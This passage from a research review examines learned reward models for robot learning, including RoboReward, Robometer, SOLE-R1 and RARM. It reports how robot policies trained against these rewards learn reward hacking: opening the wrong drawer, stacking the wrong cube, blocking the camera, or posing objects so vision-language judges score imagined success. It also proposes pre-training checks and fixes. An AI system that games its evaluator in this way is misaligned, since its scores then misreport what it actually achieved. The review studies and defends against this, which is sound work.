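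Tan and colleagues accept that a learning robot will reach situations their data don't cover, so they propose an optional check that estimates progress twice, once by comparing the current image with the start and once by comparing it with the goal. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.4, they differ by two thirds of their average, and the method gives the new estimate less weight. This should catch some unfamiliar situations, but both estimates come from the same network, so they can agree and both be wrong. Tian and colleagues argue more generally that a false positive rate is very hard to calibrate without failures to measure it on.

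### Changing the instruction or the ending

Lee and colleagues made failures for RoboReward by pairing successful videos with rewritten instructions, and by cutting successful videos short while keeping the original instruction. A video that stops when the gripper reaches the drawer handle, for example, shows an unfinished task. DVD's training data had no examples of unfinished tasks. RoboReward's scores run from 1 (no success) to 5 (complete).

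The clipped videos reduced the average error on the team's benchmark from 1.08 to 0.85 points, on top of the gain from rewriting instructions. But neither kind of artificial failure reduced the error on the part of the benchmark that comes from RoboArena, which was 0.80 without them and 0.81 with both. All versions of the model had trained on 7,337 RoboArena attempts, which include real failures with human scores.

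Lee and colleagues conclude that real failures from one type of robot are not enough for a general reward model, and that artificial ones add the missing variety. The result fits that conclusion, but the benchmark can't confirm it, because its only real failures come from RoboArena, which has one type of robot, and the team made the rest with the same rewriting and clipping it used for the training data.

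The full benchmark has 2,831 human-checked examples from 14 types of robot. The table gives the average error in points for seven of the 22 models tested.

| Model | Whole benchmark | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

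Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward 8B from Qwen3-VL 8B. The training cut the model's error by 0.23 points on the whole benchmark but by only 0.08 on RoboArena, so most of the improvement is on examples that resemble the artificial training data. GPT-5 mini's second place is also somewhat suspect, because the team used that model to plan the failures and validate the scores. The human checkers saw its reasoning before accepting or rejecting each example.

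A test on a real robot arm gives better evidence that RoboReward is useful. Lee and colleagues started with a policy that seldom succeeded at two tasks and trained it with three rewards, each given at the end of an attempt. The table gives success rates in per cent over 20 trials.

| Reward used in training | Putting a toy monkey on a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5 | 10 |
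| Human judgement | 75 | 90 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |

Across both tasks, the robot succeeded in 26 of 40 trials after training with RoboReward and 11 of 40 after training with Gemini, a gap too large for chance in the trials alone to explain. It succeeded in 33 after training with human judgement, but the gap between that result and RoboReward's is less certain. The two settings were new to RoboReward, but its training data included 3,826 videos of the same type of arm in household scenes.

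Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained on robotics data, made mistakes much like the missed handle in the two-number example. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slipped to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed closed. When the robot opened the drawer, Gemini gave the attempt a 2. It also gave a 5 to an attempt that ended with the monkey still in the gripper above the towel.

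Lee and colleagues then asked the model to describe the same videos. It named the objects correctly, including a can labelled "Green Beans". But it described the gripper closing around the handle and dragging the box in the failed attempt, and the monkey being placed on the towel. For the successful attempt, its description stopped before the drawer opened. The model seems to have recognised the scene and filled in a typical sequence of events. Training on more successes would do little to discourage this, because the typical sequence is what actually happens in a successful video.

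### Learning from comparisons between attempts

Even when researchers have real robot failures, scoring them is hard. If a robot carries a marker to a pen holder and drops it beside the holder, different people will score its final progress differently, perhaps as 0, 0.5 or 0.9. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by training on comparisons, so nobody has to decide how much progress the failed attempt made, only that a successful attempt at the same task is better.

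Robometer is a vision-language model that can take an instruction and two videos. One output estimates the probability that the first video fulfils the instruction better, and training uses the same kind of cross-entropy loss as DVD. Other outputs estimate progress and success at each frame of the first video. Progress labels for successful videos come from elapsed time, and failed attempts without a score have no progress label. Each video supplies eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

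The training pairs come from three sources:

- A successful and a failed attempt at the same instruction, or two attempts with different human scores.
- Two videos of different tasks, only one of which matches the instruction.
- A successful clip and a rewound version of it, as in ReWiND.

When a robot uses Robometer as a reward, the model receives only one video, so the comparisons can help only by improving the network that all the outputs share. Processing both videos together during training seems to help. When Liang and colleagues scored each video separately and compared the scores, as Mattson and colleagues did in their preference model, the correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.64 to 0.33.

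Most of the 1.06 million entries in the dataset used in *Robometer* (2026) are not failures. Each entry pairs a video with an instruction, so one recording can count several times. According to the paper's figures, about 80% of the entries come from robot demonstration collections. Collections that mix successes and failures supply about 140,000 entries, of which about 102,000 are simulated. Real recordings from these mixed collections make up about 4% of the total, and some of those are successes. *Robometer* therefore tests the effect of adding a small share of real failures to a very large number of successes.

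Liang and colleagues tested versions of the model on robots and scenes that were not in the training data. The table shows how well each version's final scores matched the true order of failed, partly successful and successful attempts (Kendall's tau), and the gap between its scores for successes and failures.

| Training | Ranking of attempts | Gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.31 | 0.08 |
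| Progress labels and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Full method | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| Full method without rewound videos | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Full method without pairs from different tasks | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Full method without pairs of better and worse attempts | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Comparisons made entirely from successful videos account for about two thirds of the improvement from 0.31 to 0.64. Removing rewound videos also does more harm than removing the pairs of recorded attempts. Artificial failures thus contributed more than recorded ones, although recorded failures still helped and there were far fewer of them. The second and last rows both lack comparisons with recorded failures, yet their rankings differ by 0.05, so small differences in this table may not mean much.

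Failures help more when they resemble the ones in the test. In a simulated version of the experiment, the failures in both the training and test data were successful demonstrations with random noise added to their actions. Adding failures of this kind to the training data raised the ranking score from 0.74 to 0.92. A robot's own failures should have a similar advantage when the reward model judges that robot.

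Robometer also ranked attempts better than RoboReward. The version of RoboReward with the same underlying model scored 0.50. Robometer scored 0.55 when Liang and colleagues trained it on RoboReward's data and 0.64 when they used their own larger, more varied dataset, so the data accounts for more of the lead than the training method does. The measure is somewhat unfair to RoboReward because its five-point scores often tie, and a tied pair earns no credit. But Robometer also did better on RoboReward's own benchmark after training on the same data, with an average error of 0.75 points against 0.85. The larger RoboReward 8B had the lowest error, at 0.67.

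The survey that introduced RRM-Bench-1K independently found the same order between Robometer and the smaller RoboReward on ranking finished attempts. Liang and colleagues also found this order when they compared policies trained with the two rewards.

Training on failures is not enough by itself. Liang and colleagues trained an enlarged version of ReWiND's network on the full dataset of a million entries, including the failures and comparisons, but its ranking score on new robots was 0.01, no better than chance. Unlike Robometer, that network did not start from a model pretrained on images and text.

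General pretraining may even substitute for some training on robot failures. In RRM-Bench-1K, GPT-6.1 Sol accepted far fewer failed attempts as successes than VLAC-Cut, which had trained on robot failures. A specialised model trained on failures can therefore still be worse at recognising them than a strong general model. The result doesn't show that a model needs no robot failures, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-6.1 Sol's training data, which may include some.

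### What human video adds

Du, Konyushkova and colleagues showed in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023) that human video can be difficult to judge. They used human labels to adapt Flamingo, an early vision-language model, to classify whether a video showed a completed task. It generalized better than purpose-built reward models to new wording and new scenes in a simulated household and on a real robot. Unseen first-person videos of people in everyday places were the hardest of the three domains. This result doesn't show whether human video is useful for training. Its variety makes it hard to judge but may also make it good training material.

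In early experiments by Liang and colleagues, training only on human video from EPIC-KITCHENS helped their model predict rewards for robots, but training only on EgoDex, another first-person collection, did not. They suspect that the cluttered and varied kitchens made the difference. They give no numbers for either experiment, so the size of the benefit is unknown. PROGRESSOR could separate successful from failed robot pushes after training on the same kitchen videos, which also suggests that human video can help a model judge robots.

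The final Robometer dataset contains 37,030 human-only entries from EPIC-KITCHENS, about 3.5% of the total. The team used these videos only in comparisons because their start and end times are too unreliable for progress labels. Human video can still supply artificial failures for these comparisons, because a clip of someone opening a fridge can be rewound or paired with the wrong instruction, just as a robot clip can.

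Robo-Dopamine trains on 35 million samples drawn from about 3,400 hours of real-robot, simulated and first-person human video. Its main results are for a model trained on the whole mixture, so we can't tell from them how much the human video contributed. DVD's older experiments varied the human video separately and found a clear benefit, but they used only a few hundred robot clips and easy tasks. Now that hundreds of thousands of robot recordings are available, human video adds less variety, and neither source contains many examples of failed grasps in which the gripper closes on nothing.

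## Does the reward stay reliable when a policy is trained against it?

Most tests of reward models, including RRM-Bench-1K, use recorded attempts. A policy in training keeps producing new attempts, and training makes it produce more of whatever scores well. If the reward model wrongly gives a high score to a behaviour that appears in only a few recordings, that behaviour can become the policy's usual one.

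Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 recorded attempts at opening a drawer from 0 to 1 and gets 999 exactly right. In the remaining attempt, the arm blocks the camera's view of the closed drawer, and the model gives a 1 instead of a 0. The average error is 0.001. But a policy that learns to block the camera every time will get a perfect score without opening the drawer. Its regret, the true reward it loses compared with the best possible policy, is 1, the highest possible value.

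Fluri and colleagues (2025) showed that low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret after optimisation. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites this result as background to its robot experiments. As the drawer example shows, regret can be high despite low error only if the faulty score belongs to behaviour that is rare in the recordings but within the policy's reach. If a behaviour makes up a share q of the recordings and the average error is ε, the average error on that behaviour can't exceed ε/q. With ε = 0.001, the limit is 0.01 for a behaviour that makes up a tenth of the recordings, but 1 for a behaviour that makes up a thousandth. A low enough error would guarantee low regret if the recordings covered everything the policy might do, but recordings of a robot arm can't cover that much.

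The damage also depends on how hard the robot searches for high scores. Suppose 1% of attempts earn an undeserved score higher than that of any real success. An attempt chosen at random is one of these 1% of the time, the highest-scoring of 10 attempts is about 10% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 is 63% of the time. Training a policy can push this share towards 100%. For this reason, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* recommends testing a reward model on easier jobs, such as choosing between candidate actions, before training a policy on it.

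### Opening the wrong drawer

Luo and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer starts partly open, and an attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the arm fails at the task and pulls the upper drawer out by more than another 20 mm. The starting policy, trained on demonstrations, succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%.

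The policy then made 5,040 attempts in each training run. In some runs, the only reward came at the end of each attempt and was Robometer's estimate of the probability that the robot had succeeded. In others, the reward was the true opening of the middle drawer, taken from the simulator. The table shows the average change in each outcome, in percentage points, over three to five runs per reward.

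| Reward used in training | Change in success | Change in wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| True completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training on Robometer raised the success rate, but it also made the robot almost as likely to open the wrong drawer as the right one. Training with true completion as the reward produced no statistically significant change in wrong-drawer failures. The policy, cabinet and training procedure were the same, so the difference comes from the reward. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 9 points in all five Robometer runs, and three further runs gave similar results.

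Robometer's published recipe rewards predicted progress and ends an attempt once the estimated probability of success exceeds 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, 89% of failures involving the wrong drawer exceeded this threshold, compared with 73% of successes.

The behaviour also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on a Franka arm in front of a matching cabinet, with 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, but only to 10.0% after training on true completion. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with true completion.

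No policy was trained on the physical robot, so these trials don't directly show what would happen if Robometer scored real video during training. But when Robometer scored real videos of the starting policy, it gave wrong-drawer failures an average of 0.59 and successes an average of 0.34. There were only 10 such failures and 13 successes, but the result suggests that the mistake isn't limited to simulated images.

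Robometer seems to recognise the action but ignore which drawer the instruction names. The researchers rescored simulated videos with the instruction "open the top drawer". Videos in which the robot opened the middle drawer averaged 0.75, while those in which it opened the top drawer averaged 0.60. With the instruction "pick up the cup", both averages fell below 0.02. RoboReward-8B also scored the middle-drawer videos higher when the instruction named the top drawer. Luo and colleagues recommend training reward models on failures in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

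### Why success and failure can rise together

The mathematics of training explains how wrong-drawer failures can increase even when successes score higher. Suppose an attempt can have several outcomes. Outcome i has frequency p_i under the starting policy and earns reward r_i. A common form of training chooses new frequencies q_i to maximise

Σ_i q_i r_i − β Σ_i q_i ln(q_i / p_i)

The first sum is the expected reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new frequencies have moved from the old ones, and β sets the penalty for moving. The frequencies must add up to 1, so at the maximum, shifting a little frequency from one outcome to another can't increase the total. This means that r_i − β ln(q_i / p_i) must be the same for every outcome, which gives

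q_i = p_i exp(r_i / β) / Σ_k p_k exp(r_k / β)

Each outcome's new frequency is therefore proportional to its old frequency times exp(r_i / β). The table shows an example with invented rewards and β = 0.5.

| Outcome | Old frequency | Reward | exp(r/β) | Old frequency × exp(r/β) | New frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 17% | 0.80 | 4.95 | 0.84 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 4.48 | 0.63 | 25% |
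| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.49 | 1.03 | 41% |

The reward in this example correctly scores the right drawer above the wrong one, but the wrong drawer still becomes much more common. When training changes the policy only slightly, an outcome becomes more frequent if its average reward is above the overall average. Here the overall average was only 0.38, because most of the old attempts were failures that achieved little and scored 0.20. Both drawers score well above 0.38, so both become more common while the other failures become less common.

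Optimizing the policy harder, with β = 0.02, would fix this example by raising the correct drawer's share to 94%. But if the rewards were swapped, so that the wrong drawer earned 0.80 and the correct one 0.75, success would still rise at first, to 31% with β = 0.5, and then fall to 9% with β = 0.02. We can't distinguish these cases from a rising success rate early in training.

Luo and colleagues also observed the worse case. In a restricted experiment, they left the policy unchanged and trained only the choice among 24 fixed noise inputs that determine the policy's actions. In one run, successes fell from 12 of 64 attempts to 4, while wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

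For the full policy, the formula predicted from the starting policy's recorded attempts that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2 points. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2 points. β was set to match the gain in reward that training had produced, so the agreement on the size of the changes is weaker evidence for the formula than it looks. The formula also can't account for new behaviour, because it only changes how often the starting policy's existing behaviours occur.

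A stronger penalty or earlier stopping doesn't remove the problem. In a second drawer experiment with a different starting policy, wrong-drawer failures increased by 0.7, 2.0, 2.7 and 3.8 points at four successive checkpoints. Stopping earlier would have limited both this increase and the gain in success.

### How an accuracy score hides the mistake

Before training began, Robometer would have passed a common accuracy test, AUROC, which measures the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. Its AUROC on the starting policy's attempts was 0.850, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the only failures included were attempts at the wrong drawer, its AUROC was 0.539, hardly better than guessing.

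The overall figure is an average weighted by how common each kind of failure is:

A_all = λ A_wrong + (1 − λ) A_other

Here λ is the share of failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer. There were 424 failures, of which 72 were of this kind, so λ = 0.17. The AUROC for the other failures was 0.914, which gives

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 ≈ 0.850

The overall AUROC would still have been about 0.76 even if every wrong-drawer failure had scored above every success, so the test mainly measures whether Robometer can recognise attempts that achieved little.

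In the experiment with the second starting policy, the overall AUROC was 0.813, but a success scored above a wrong-drawer failure only 37% of the time. Thirteen of the 16 highest-scoring attempts, out of nearly 21,000, had opened the wrong drawer.

### A prediction made before training

Luo and colleagues next used the formula to predict results on another task before training on it. A simulated robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mainly by its position, so when it stacked the wrong cube, it usually did so instead of stacking the right one. The result therefore depended on whether Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one position than from the other.

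Robometer gave higher rewards for stacking the cube from the second position, whether that cube was red or a similar colour. The team predicted that training a policy on Robometer's reward would increase wrong stacks when the near-red decoy was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement, while training on true success eliminated them.

With the two cubes swapped, training on Robometer eliminated wrong stacks and raised success to 88%, as predicted. This is weak evidence that Robometer can tell the cubes apart, because the red cube was in the position that Robometer rewarded more. A laboratory that tested only this arrangement could easily have concluded that the reward was reliable. The team also correctly predicted that wrong stacks would not increase in a third arrangement, in which training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one.

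### When the score and the task come apart

In the drawer experiments, the starting policy already succeeded some of the time. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained policies from random behaviour, with a learned reward as the only training signal. Their reward model, also called SOLE-R1, describes in words what has changed in the video before estimating progress. They tested it alongside general vision-language models and specialised reward models on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot.

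The team compared perceived success, the highest progress score the reward model assigned during an attempt, with true success, measured by the highest true reward. A policy with high perceived success but low true success has learned to exploit the reward. If both are low, the reward model has usually scored the failure correctly but given the policy too little guidance to improve.

Policies trained on SOLE-R1's reward succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Gemini. With GPT-5 and the Gemini models, the main cause of failure was reward hacking, while SOLE-R1 more often gave too little guidance. Some policies learned to position objects or the camera so that the general models scored them as successful. These models sometimes mistook a blocked view for a lifted object, or a gripper near an object for a grasp. In a manual review of 100 attempts,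 42% of GPT-5's errors and 9% of SOLE-R1's were classified as imagined success.

These results are strong evidence that a reward model can rate a policy's attempts as successful when the policy has learned almost nothing useful. The measure of perceived success is somewhat harsh on the reward models, because one mistaken estimate during an attempt can raise it. The general models are also no longer current. GPT-6.1 Sol misclassified few failures as successes in RRM-Bench-1K, but no policy was trained against it there.

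Results for SOLE-R1 also add to Mattson and colleagues' evidence that ranking recordings well doesn't guarantee a reward that works in training. In RRM-Bench-1K, SOLE-R1's final scores matched the true order of attempts less well than Robometer's, with a Kendall's tau of 0.20 against 0.47. But in Schroeder and colleagues' training experiments, policies trained with Robometer's reward almost never succeeded except in one simulator, while those trained with SOLE-R1's did much better. The two comparisons used different tasks, and SOLE-R1's developers ran the training one, but the reversal is large.

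Training on unsuccessful behaviour was one reason SOLE-R1 was harder to exploit. Its training data included simulated attempts made by inserting random actions into demonstrations. When the researchers removed these attempts but kept successful videos with reversed segments, reward hacking increased substantially. Reversed video evidently didn't cover enough of the mistakes that policies made. Removing the written reasoning mostly made the reward too flat or noisy to learn from, rather than easier to exploit.

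A robot can also complete a task in a way that people would reject. In one recording that Tian and colleagues examined, a robot spills some nuts outside the plate while pouring them from a cup, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND keep rising. The high rewards for the lid that hit a bowl show the same fault. Tian and colleagues didn't train policies on these rewards, so they didn't measure whether spills and collisions would increase, but a reward that rises during a collision doesn't discourage collisions.

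Better recognition of success wouldn't solve this by itself. In the drawer experiment, the simulator's reward for true completion measured the middle drawer perfectly but didn't account for anything else. Training on it produced a 3.7-point increase in the share of attempts that opened the middle drawer and also pulled the upper one further out.

### Do the five earlier methods have the same problem?

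The results for Robometer, RoboReward, GPT-5 and Gemini concern large vision-language models, so they only suggest what might happen with Concept2Robot, DVD, LOReL, AVID and XIRL. Luo and colleagues included one older kind of reward, LIV, which measures how well an image matches a sentence. They tested it by training the choice among fixed noise inputs. When the stacking task included a blue decoy, wrong stacks increased in all four runs, and in one run successes fell from 20 in 64 attempts to 6. On the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures didn't clearly increase in any of the six LIV runs. The problem evidently isn't limited to the newest models, but it depends on the task.

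Concept2Robot and DVD seem especially likely to reward the wrong object, because their training labels don't name the object. LOReL is somewhat protected, since its negative examples can pair an instruction about the left drawer with a recording of the right drawer. Luo and colleagues want wrong-object failures like this in the training data. With AVID's human checks, an attempt on the wrong drawer would become a negative example.

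If XIRL's embedding captures which drawer is open, opening the wrong one should earn a low reward. XIRL is more likely to fail by rewarding an image whose embedding is close to the goal's for an unrelated reason. Its success at sweeping blocks doesn't rule this out, because the unchanging background left few such images for the policy to find.

The methods also differ in how heavily they optimize against their rewards. DVD and LOReL use the score only for planning, while Concept2Robot trains each policy for a long time, which gives it many more chances to exploit errors in the reward. The Minecraft agent that learned to look at the sky was trained on MineCLIP, so rewards that don't come from a large robotic model can also be exploited.

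### Checking the reward on the starting policy

The formula suggests a test that researchers can run before training. Luo and colleagues recommend the following procedure.

1. Run the starting policy and record its attempts.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score every attempt with the reward model.
4. Reject the reward if wrong-object failures score higher on average than the attempts they could replace.

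For the drawer, a wrong-object failure could replace any other attempt, so the test compares the reward for these failures with the average for all attempts. Robometer gave wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, which correctly predicted that these failures would increase. For stacking, the test compares failures with successful stacks. Its predictions were correct in all nine experiments with full policy training, and the team had made seven of them beforehand.

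The test needs 120 to 512 labelled attempts, while a single training run produces 5,040. A person could label 120 to 512 real videos. But the researchers must know which failures to look for, and the starting policy must already produce some of them. In the camera-blocking example, the test would find nothing if the starting policy never blocked the camera.

If a reward fails the test, changing the instruction is unlikely to fix it. The team tried subtracting the score for "open the top drawer" from the score for "open the middle drawer". The difference was higher for wrong-drawer failures than for successes, because Robometer didn't associate either instruction with the right drawer.

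A small success classifier worked better. It was trained for the drawer task on 384 attempts labelled by the simulator, including attempts by policies that had trained on learned rewards. In the experiment with the second starting policy, using this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points, compared with 8.4 for Robometer alone, and did not increase wrong-drawer failures. Multiplying the two scores gave about the same result as the classifier alone, so Robometer added nothing measurable. The classifier needed labels for this one task, about three times as many as the key presses AVID needed for each of its tasks.

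### Removing misleading changes from the images

Luo and colleagues also found a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they put every object that the instruction doesn't name back in its initial position, render the images again and score them with Robometer. If the robot opened only the upper drawer by mistake, the new images show that drawer where it started, so the attempt gets a low score. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19.

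Training on the re-rendered images raised success by 14.1 points, with no statistically significant change in wrong-drawer failures. Training on true completion gave similar results. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had failed, success rose from 19% to 82%, with no wrong stacks at the end. The improvement also carried over to the physical robot, which opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back didn't help, so the improvement came from the reset.

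The method requires a simulator that can move objects back, and someone must specify which objects the instruction names. A physical robot can use a policy trained this way, but it can't re-render its own camera images. The reset also hides damage. If the robot knocks over a glass that the instruction doesn't mention, the re-rendered images show it standing. Withholding reward whenever an unnamed object moves would discourage such accidents, but this failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers.

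### Withholding uncertain rewards

A reward model can also refuse to reward progress when it is unsure. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RARM*, compare short clips of the robot's attempt with clips from one successful demonstration. A network trained on general videos finds the best match, and the matched clip's position in the demonstration gives the estimate of progress. The estimate counts only if the match is strong enough:

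p_t = m_t if g_t ≥ δ and m_t > p_{t−1}; otherwise p_t = p_{t−1}

Here m_t is the matched position, g_t is the strength of the match, δ is the threshold for that part of the demonstration, and p_t is the accepted progress. The robot gets a reward of 1 when p_t rises and 0 otherwise. Suppose accepted progress is 0.4 and a new clip best matches the demonstration at 0.7, but the strength of the match is below the threshold. Progress stays at 0.4 and the reward is 0. If the robot later reaches 0.5 with a match above the threshold, the reward is 1. Because accepted progress never falls, the robot can't get more reward by undoing and repeating a step, but it also gets no penalty for dropping something.

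The team used RARM's reward to improve an existing policy on a two-armed robot. The table gives successes out of 30 trials, before practice and after 90 practice attempts with each reward.

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Taking an eraser out of a box | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
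| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

RARM's lead is large on the last two tasks. On the handover task, training with Robometer's step-by-step reward worked less well than training with a reward given only for success, so frequent but unreliable rewards can be worse than rare, accurate ones.

It's less clear how much of RARM's advantage comes from withholding uncertain rewards. Removing the threshold for withholding them reduced success on two simulated tasks, where the robot also received a true success signal. The threshold also made a large difference in cloth folding, but that result comes from a single pair of recordings. The failed attempt earned half as much reward as the successful one when the threshold was applied, and 1.89 times as much when it was removed.

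RARM needs a successful demonstration of every task, and its developers expect trouble with repeated steps and with large changes in viewpoint or embodiment. RARM sets its threshold by comparing the demonstration with itself, without using any failures. It can reject a clip that looks unlike the demonstration, but an arm pulling the wrong drawer might look similar enough to pass. Yang and colleagues measured whether policies succeeded but did not count wrong-object failures separately. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* also points out that nobody has tested whether RARM's confidence falls when the camera can't see the relevant part of the scene.
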